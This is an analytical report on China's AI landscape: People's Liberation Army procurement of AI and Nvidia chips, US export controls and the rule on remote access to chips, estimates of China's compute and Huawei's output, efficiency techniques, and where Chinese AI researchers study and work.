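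The results suggest that military-civil fusion is partly working. Private vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. But CSET can't show that the policy caused this, since China's technology sector was growing quickly anyway. Newcomers also face barriers, as many requests exclude companies less than three years old and state firms still have the market for major weapons largely to themselves.

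The awards with a published price total $535.5 million over two years. China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year, so these awards can only be a small part of what the PLA spends on AI. The number of awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although CSET reports 16%.

An earlier CSET study of contracts from 2020 found that the PLA was already buying AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, maintenance, navigation and target recognition. The main addition since then has been large language models.

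### American chips and Chinese models

The PLA was also ordering American-designed AI chips in that earlier period, according to a separate CSET brief. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones since October 2022, but military buyers still request them. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report finding hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware from 2023 to 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Another unit asked to rent time on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips, which would have let it use the chips without importing any itself.

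*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) describes the supply chain, using more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. Costello works for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. His team identified 374 companies in the trade, including shell companies and other middlemen, and found American chips inside servers that sellers called "domestic". The A100, which the United States banned from export to China in 2022, appeared in 177 records. But WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages, so the export controls have made buying harder.

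Nvidia disputes the importance of such findings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Many PLA requests do require domestic technology. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports that Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that an advanced AI system usually needs at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the records show.

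The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to use models that DeepSeek and Alibaba had already paid to train. A few good chips are enough to run an open-weight model of moderate size or adapt it to a military task, so the PLA can benefit from companies' large training runs without buying many chips itself. Rizzo's point still applies if the PLA wants to train a frontier model, which nobody could do with sixteen H100s.

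Procurement documents show that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants to use DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents that called for DeepSeek-based tools over about six months. The two counts probably overlap, because Jamestown had shared its research with Reuters. Reuters could not verify all the tenders.

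The military wants AI for tasks ranging from office work to combat. In August 2025 a unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other buyers asked for one DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and another to support propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a closed network for practising cyberattacks and defence.

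Two US House committees have since investigated, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). They quote a notice for a cyber range that closely matches the wording of the Anhui request, so the two may describe the same purchase. They also found an October 2024 request for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network, and a January 2026 request for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The committees did not identify any live cyber operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

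The committees' most unusual claim is that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits show a channel between the unit and the company, but they don't say what the visitors discussed.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, the defence ministry and the state arms maker Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. Huawei declined to comment on the military use of its chips. The tenders don't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba cooperated, because a defence contractor can use their open-weight models without contacting them. Visits to a company's offices would be better evidence of cooperation if the committees could establish the purpose of the visits.

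Chinese military researchers have also used American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). One way to do this is distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, without access to that model's parameters or the chips that trained it. Such research is further from deployment than a purchase, though, and may never produce a system that the PLA can use.

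### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics write openly about what could go wrong with military AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject published from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the writers he cites think the United States is ahead. A group at Tsinghua wrote that military AI in China "is still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers somewhat exaggerated.

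Their most basic complaint is that they lack good data. China hasn't fought a war in over four decades, so it has no recent combat records to train AI systems on. Exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles, and simulations are expensive. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy add that the military still keeps some records on paper and seldom digitises them. Even data from a real war would be hard to label, because enemies try to deceive and commanders often don't know what they have seen.

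The authors suggest generating artificial data, developing algorithms that can learn from few examples, and paying commercial firms to process the military's existing data. The last suggestion may help explain why the PLA is now looking for new suppliers, although nobody has shown that these authors influence its purchases.

They also doubt that the systems would work reliably, and they consider the PLA's technical standards and testing too weak. A neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) may perform well in an exercise but fail in unfamiliar conditions, and an enemy can make the network mistake one object for another by slightly altering an image. Some of them worry that a commander will reject good advice because the software can't explain it, while others fear that he will accept bad advice because it came from a computer.

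Escalation is the gravest danger discussed by the writers Bresnick cites. Most of them think AI could make wars more likely or harder to contain, for example by encouraging one side to strike first. A false alarm or an unseen cyberattack could start a conflict before anyone has time to check what happened. Several warn about using AI in nuclear command or early-warning systems, and some warn about losing control of AI altogether. The writers still generally support developing military AI because they see it as the PLA's best chance of defeating a stronger opponent.

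These articles predate most of the purchases, and all but the last predate ChatGPT. Language models have since made it easier to analyse text and to work with little data of one's own, but China still lacks combat experience and neural networks are still hard to explain. Censorship may also have removed the sharpest criticism, so the writers could have had greater doubts than they published.

### The limits China says it accepts

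China made its clearest commitment on military AI in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification, and it covers only that decision. The Chinese authors worry about the early-warning systems that leaders would use to tell whether an attack was under way, which the statement doesn't mention. None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe is for AI to launch nuclear weapons, but the PLA would be very unlikely to publish such a request.

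China's position on autonomous weapons would prohibit very little, though it sounds strict. At UN talks in Geneva in 2018, its diplomats said they would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper for the same talks, China described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, almost nothing qualifies, because no commander would want a weapon he couldn't switch off.

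The PLA's purchases are compatible with China's position. A system that directs 80 aircraft meets the working paper's standard for human control as long as an operator can suspend it, even if the software performs most of the tasks. The paper treats such weapons as acceptable if they also comply with the laws of war.

China's statements about space are harder to reconcile with its purchases. The government says it "always advocates the peaceful use of outer space" and opposes an arms race there. Yet China has shown it can destroy satellites in orbit, and American intelligence agencies say it has weapons meant for use against US and allied satellites. The PLA also asked for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, a purpose that doesn't depend on how one translates the word for "target".

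The PLA seems to want most of all software that advises a commander and leaves the decision to him. Neither the nuclear statement nor the position on autonomous weapons covers such software. An officer with ten seconds to approve each target on a computer's list formally controls every strike, but he can't check many of the targets. Probasco and colleagues doubt that Beijing and Washington will make binding commitments on these systems, but think talks could still produce minimum technical standards. The two governments have now agreed to hold talks on AI in general.

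## How much computing power can China's developers use?

Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power. With smuggled chips and rented machines, they can probably use between 10% and 18%. They have four sources: Nvidia chips that the American government lets them buy, smuggled Nvidia chips, data centres abroad, and Chinese chips, above all Huawei's. The American government has restricted this supply for four years. The Chinese government now restricts it too, by keeping out American chips that Chinese companies want.

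### Chips that China may buy

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes such chips as critical for military advantage. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, responded with weaker versions that met the limits, so BIS tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that the 2024 rules aim to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

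H20 sales never recovered after Washington began to require a licence for the chip in April 2025. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Washington relented that summer, but by then Beijing was discouraging buyers. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reports that H20 sales came to only about $50 million in Nvidia's third quarter.

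President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The rules that followed in January required testing in the United States, imposed a 25% tariff and capped shipments at half the number sold to American customers. Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May that Washington had approved about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but that no chips had arrived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that Beijing was blocking the purchases to keep investment in its own industry.

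Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Washington never approved sales of the next generation, Blackwell.

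Chinese companies can still buy weaker Nvidia products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

To compare different chips, researchers convert them into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so it counts as one H100.

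*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Some of the evidence comes from customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs offices sometimes classify goods differently, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way.

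Smugglers seem unable to keep up with demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. Developers also compete with the PLA's suppliers for these chips.

Renting chips is easier, since they never enter China. Developers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips in foreign data centres (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). The rental market is big enough to make this plausible. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent.

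Until November 2026 it was mostly legal for Chinese companies to rent computing time on advanced US chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. A new rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls a significant policy shift, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

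BIS seems to have anticipated the obvious ways round this. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, and that the rule also covers a foreign customer who rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Sellers must check who a data centre's customers are. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now also need a licence, because BIS considers diversion more likely there. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, which would help an online shop but not a language model developer.

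It is too early to know how well BIS can enforce the rule. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is several times Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China, so the bank evidently thinks much of the foreign demand was really Chinese. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures without naming any.

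### What Huawei and its rivals can make

Chinese chips now make up more than half of the home market by some estimates, though these vary a good deal. The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, according to the Russian article *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). The investment research firm Bernstein estimated annual sales in dollars, as 莊 reports in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%*, citing The Economist.

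| Supplier | Share of chips, first half of 2026 (IDC) | Annual sales (Bernstein) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | about $2.0 billion (8%) |
| Huawei | 28% | $12.1 billion (50%) |
| AMD | not listed | about $3.0 billion (12%) |
| Alibaba | 7% | $1.2 billion |
| Cambricon | 5% | $2.1 billion |
| Baidu | 4% | $0.7 billion |
| Hygon | 3% | $2.0 billion |

The two firms can't be counting the same Nvidia products. IDC's share amounts to 678,000 chips, which would put the other firm's $2 billion at about $3,000 per chip, while even an RTX Pro 5500 lists at nearly $12,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said the company's share had fallen to essentially zero, but he was lobbying for looser controls at the time. All three accounts show Nvidia declining. It once had about 95% of the market, and IDC's count of its chips fell by 44% in a year.

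The number and quality of chips Huawei can produce depend first on manufacturing equipment. Factories print circuits with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which China can't buy. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines. It has made 7-nanometre chips this way, which are several generations behind the best. Graylin's Chinese contacts thought a usable domestic EUV machine was about five years away.

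The extra exposures also lower the yield, the share of chips that work. Each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, and a mistake ruins the chip. If yield falls from 80% to 40%, the factory needs twice as many silicon wafers for the same output. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders' estimates of its output involve a lot of guesswork.

The tightest limit at the moment is high-bandwidth memory. An AI processor constantly fetches numbers from memory, and with slow memory it spends much of its time waiting. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but thinks Huawei's chips will still be three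 to four years behind.

Software is also a constraint. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have years of code that depends on it. Huawei's alternative, CANN, is supposedly about 80% compatible, but engineers still have to move their models over and tune them. Graylin and his colleagues count this engineering time as part of China's compute shortage, which seems right, because a team that spends three months adapting a model to new chips could have spent that time improving the model.

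Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. In July it showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips so that they work like one computer. This is a workable but expensive way to train a model, and it does less to reduce the cost of answering each user's question.

### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, the usual source for China's share, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the share was falling. The estimate counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71%, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

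ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, asked the broader question of how much computing power China can use. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and foreign cloud access, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. The two didn't compare numbers until they had finished, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that the second estimate involved more guessing and that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

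Dividing by a world total of 15 to 20 million gives China a share of roughly 13% to 18%. Epoch's smuggling report implies a smaller stock of about 2 million, or 10% to 13%. These shares are rough because the dates don't quite match. They are higher than 5% mostly because they include chips that Chinese companies smuggled or rented, and Washington is now trying to close off both sources.

The gap in training compute is probably even wider. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. It also cites Goldman Sachs figures for spending in 2026: about $764 billion by the largest American cloud companies and $102 billion by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Chinese companies would therefore have less compute even if they could buy any chip they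 wanted.

### Electricity

China has far less trouble powering its chips. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding capacity quickly, while American developers often wait years for a grid connection. Heffernan lists power for data centres among the areas where China is catching up fastest, though his article gives little detail.

By a rough calculation, China's AI chips need only a small share of its electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch's January 2026 estimate that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts. At the same rate, China's 2.7 million would need about 1.8 gigawatts. Running all year, they would use some 16 terawatt-hours, less than 0.2% of the roughly 10,000 that China consumes. If Chinese chips needed three times as much power for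 the same work, the total would still be under 0.5%. Cheap and plentiful power therefore lets Huawei sell large clusters of inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

### How many chips does one training run take?

A simple formula gives the number of chips a developer needs to train a model:

chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

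Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer gets in practice. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 FLOP and must finish in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 8×10^14 FLOP per second would do about 2.5×10^21 FLOP in that time, so the run would need about 40,000 chips.

莊 gives Huawei's Ascend 950PR a speed of 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic and Nvidia's H100 a speed of 3.96×10^15. But Nvidia's figure applies only when the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros, which developers can rarely arrange in training. The H100's usable peak is about 2×10^15. The American export rule implies the same figure. It rates a chip by its speed multiplied by the number of bits, and its limit of 12 million points for 750 H100s works out at 16,000 each, or about 2×10^15 FLOP per second at 8 bits.

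| Chip | Peak FLOP per second | Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 8×10^14 | about 40,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1×10^15 | about 32,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 2×10^15 | about 16,000 |

In theory, Huawei could supply such a run with four of its largest SuperPoDs. IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei chips in six months suggests that 32,000 would take about ten days to ship. Yet developers still go abroad to train, and the reason must be something the formula leaves out.

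The formula leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which largely determine utilisation. If Huawei's chips reached only 25% utilisation, the run would need about 51,000 of them. In a cluster that size, some chips fail every day, so the developer must repeatedly save its work and restart. The formula also covers only the final run, but developers use a lot of compute on experiments beforehand and on serving users afterwards. 莊 considers the 950PR a good substitute for the H20 in running models, but thinks Huawei is about a generation behind in large-scale training.

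The new limit on renting is strict. By the same formula, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 750 H100s would take more than five years.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Developers can also reduce the amount of arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model divides its network into many parts, or "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about 18 times as much.

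Using only a few experts at a time doesn't save memory, however, because any expert may be needed next. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An Ascend 950PR chip has 112 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model takes 25 chips. The design that suits China's shortage of processing power therefore puts more strain on its supply of memory.

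Lower numerical precision saves memory and speeds up calculation. If developers store each parameter in 4 bits, K3 fits on 13 chips, and the 950PR calculates about 1.6 times as fast. But lower precision also increases rounding error, which can make training unstable or answers worse, so developers usually keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, takes a lot of computation when texts are long. A text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs to compare, and doubling its length quadruples the number. Selecting 2,000 relevant earlier tokens for each new one cuts the number to about 200 million, a 25-fold reduction, but the selection can miss relevant tokens. DeepSeek has used a method of this kind, and another that compresses what the model stores about earlier text.

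American developers use most of these techniques too. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model helps a company with few chips keep developing models, but a company with many can use the same method to train a model twice the size.

Chinese developers therefore still have to divide their chips between training new models and serving users. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot still planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. In the article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, explains that open weights let other companies serve the model on their own hardware. Moonshot gives up some revenue this way but gains users it couldn't have served itself.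 Chan doesn't think scarce computing power fully explains why Chinese developers release their weights.

The government is rationing chips as well. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips first for running models.

### Do the controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

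Nearly every measure of quantity favors the supporters of the controls. Huawei makes a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and buyers pay triple for smuggled servers. DeepSeek and Zhipu have both said that compute is their main bottleneck. Graylin and his colleagues heard that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind, and they mention projections made in the US Congress that China won't match the H200 until 2028, four years after it came out.

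Critics answer that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Nine of the eleven that IDC tracks shipped more chips than a year before. Bernstein expects domestic chip sales to grow by 74% a year, and to rise from 39% of Chinese demand in 2026 to more than 100% in 2028. Graylin adds that Chinese companies that have rebuilt their software for Huawei's chips may never switch back, even if Washington reverses its controls. He concludes that the policy "is working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". Many of the people he spoke to in Shanghai want the controls loosened, so they had reason to stress how well they were coping.

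Market share is weak evidence for the critics' case, because Huawei's share would rise if Nvidia left the market, even if Huawei's chips never improved. Self-reliance was also state policy before the controls, so some of the investment would have happened anyway.

Beijing has mostly kept out Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently because it fears that imports would weaken demand for Chinese ones. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about a fifth to the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China can use, and a government that wanted the strongest possible models as soon as possible would let them in. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some American officials approved the sales because they hoped to slow China's push for independence. Both governments thus acted as if a lack of American chips helps Huawei, which supports the critics. But because Beijing is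 also keeping American chips out, Huawei's protected market no longer depends on Washington alone, and lifting the controls might not end it.

The controls can reduce China's compute now and still strengthen its chip industry later, so the dispute is partly about timing. The forecasts for 2028 differ enough that the outcome should help show which is closer. Bernstein expects Chinese chips to meet all domestic demand by then. Epoch thinks that Huawei could still be producing about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia if it uses only Chinese memory. Both could be right only if Chinese demand stays very small by American standards, or if other Chinese chipmakers or foreign memory make up the difference.

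## Who are China's AI researchers, and does the country keep them?

About half of the researchers at one of the world's leading AI conferences now come from China, judging by where they earned their first degree. Most of those who settle in the United States stay there, but China is keeping a growing share of its best researchers because more of them never leave. Since early 2026, the government has also reportedly required some of them to ask permission to travel.

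### Where they studied and where they work

Studies of AI talent usually start with NeurIPS, an annual conference that rejects about three-quarters of submissions. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, treats people with accepted papers as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. It uses the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin, so someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston counts as American. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* distinguishes researchers' country of origin from the country where they work, and the results differ a great deal.

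| NeurIPS | Papers accepted | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Working in China | Working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,428 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 2,671 | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | 5,290 | about 50% | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The 2019 percentages and the 2022 data on workplaces come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The 2022 data on origins come from Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The 2025 percentage is less certain. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* takes it from The Economist and describes it as the share of presenters who "began their careers" in China. This is probably the same measure, since City AM also gives 29% for 2019.

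In 2019, more AI researchers came from China than from any other country, but over five times as many worked in the United States as in China. An older MacroPolo analysis had found that the number of Chinese-educated authors rose nearly tenfold over a decade, and MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* identified brain drain as the problem.

China's brain drain had slowed by 2022. MacroPolo didn't publish the share of Chinese-educated researchers who worked in China that year, but the table allows a rough estimate. If nearly everyone at Chinese institutions had also studied in China, as in 2019, the share was about 60% (28 out of every 47), up from 37% three years earlier.

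The United States didn't lose its Chinese researchers in the meantime. They made up 27% of top researchers at American institutions in 2019 and 38% in the later Paulson study, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Both figures work out to about 16% of all authors sampled, and the conference nearly doubled in size between the two studies. China's gain came mainly from additional researchers working in China.

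China's position looks even stronger when researchers of every standard are counted. According to the data company Digital Science, cited by City AM, China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS in 2025, followed by Google.

These counts have two weaknesses. Reviewers accept a fairly steady share of papers, so "top" means top among those who submitted, and China's share would rise if many more Chinese students submitted ordinary work. The counts also underrepresent strong researchers at companies that keep their methods secret, because those companies send few papers to conferences. NeurIPS authorship is decent evidence of research talent, but weaker evidence of who can train a frontier model.

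### Who comes back from America

Sheehan and his co-author Sophie Zhuang followed up on the 2019 sample to see whether tension between the United States and China had led Chinese researchers to return home. The sample included 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked or studied at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Historically, about 90% of Chinese students who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so little seems to have changed for this group.

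The 87 had good reasons to stay in the United States. Forty-one work for American companies, more than half of them at large ones such as Google and Nvidia, and 40 are professors. But all of them were already in the United States in 2019, so their choices don't show what a student finishing a first degree in Beijing today will do. Sheehan and Zhuang think the challenge for the United States is now to attract researchers, though they admit that the data on this are limited.

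The United States kept 87% of the sample, but the ten people who went to China are important despite their small number. Two founded companies, two took senior AI jobs at big technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. He then returned to China, where he founded Moonshot AI, one of the country's main frontier developers, in 2023.

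American policy pushed some people away. From 2018, Chinese students waited months for visa renewals without knowing whether they could finish their degrees. Prosecutors charged a number of Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Meanwhile, the number of places in China where an ambitious researcher could do pathbreaking work grew from a few a decade ago to several now.

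### DeepSeek's authors

Outsiders have studied DeepSeek's staff more closely than that of any other Chinese laboratory. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up everyone credited on the company's first five papers. Their update for the Hoover Institution (2026) adds two papers.

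| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of the authors with a known history have spent their whole recorded careers in China. Most of the rest had only brief contact with the United States. In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with an American affiliation held it for just one year. But Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* (2026) exaggerates by describing DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China".

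The claim fits the senior people least well. Of the 31 authors who appear on all seven papers, only ten have only ever been at Chinese institutions, a much lower share than among all authors.

OpenAlex is not very reliable for this purpose. It mostly takes affiliations from published papers, so a person who did a master's degree in London and published nothing there can appear never to have studied or worked abroad. It can also merge people who share a name, which is a serious problem with Chinese names in Latin letters. The 2025 data place DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. They also show Wenfeng Liang, apparently DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which would be odd for someone running a Chinese hedge fund. Mistakes like these exaggerate American experience, so the share who never studied or worked abroad could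 well be higher than Hoover reports.

Zegart and Johnston also conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave. Their data can't show this because they started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so naturally most of them were in China. Measuring how many people leave the United States requires starting with people who are there. Sheehan and Zhuang did this and found that most stayed.

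Zegart and Johnston have better evidence when they question the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with untested beginners. Its 31 core authors had a median of 501 citations each in early 2025, against 338 for everyone credited as an author on OpenAI's o1 model. DeepSeek's full author list, which is a fairer comparison with OpenAI's whole team, had a median of 249, not far below. Many of the authors may be young, but a good number had published respected work before DeepSeek became famous.

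### Degrees, recruitment and visas

The Chinese government has tried to train more people and attract others from abroad. The education ministry published a plan for AI in universities in 2018 and approved AI bachelor's degrees at 35 of them in 2019. The first students on these four-year courses graduated in 2023, too late to explain the jump in the 2022 figures, which must be mostly due to older computer science and mathematics departments.

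The Chinese Communist Party launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to offer money and laboratories to scientists who came from abroad, many of them Chinese. American investigators became suspicious of those who took part. The K visa, which China introduced in October 2025, lets young foreign science and technology graduates enter without an employer's invitation. It may bring in people from other countries, but it doesn't affect Chinese citizens abroad, who need no visa to return.

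The United States has made entry harder. In 2020 President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. A large company can pay that for a star researcher, but a start-up or a university will hesitate to pay it for someone less established.

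### Permission to leave

Beijing has for years controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives at state firms. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing had extended these controls to private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some founders, researchers and executives now need approval before any trip abroad, according to the version of the report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their travel plans.

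In September Bloomberg added that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry didn't respond to questions about either. Nobody has published the list or said how long it is. The evidence that DeepSeek asked some staff to hand in their passports is thinner. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, attributes the claim to The Information, a technology news site.

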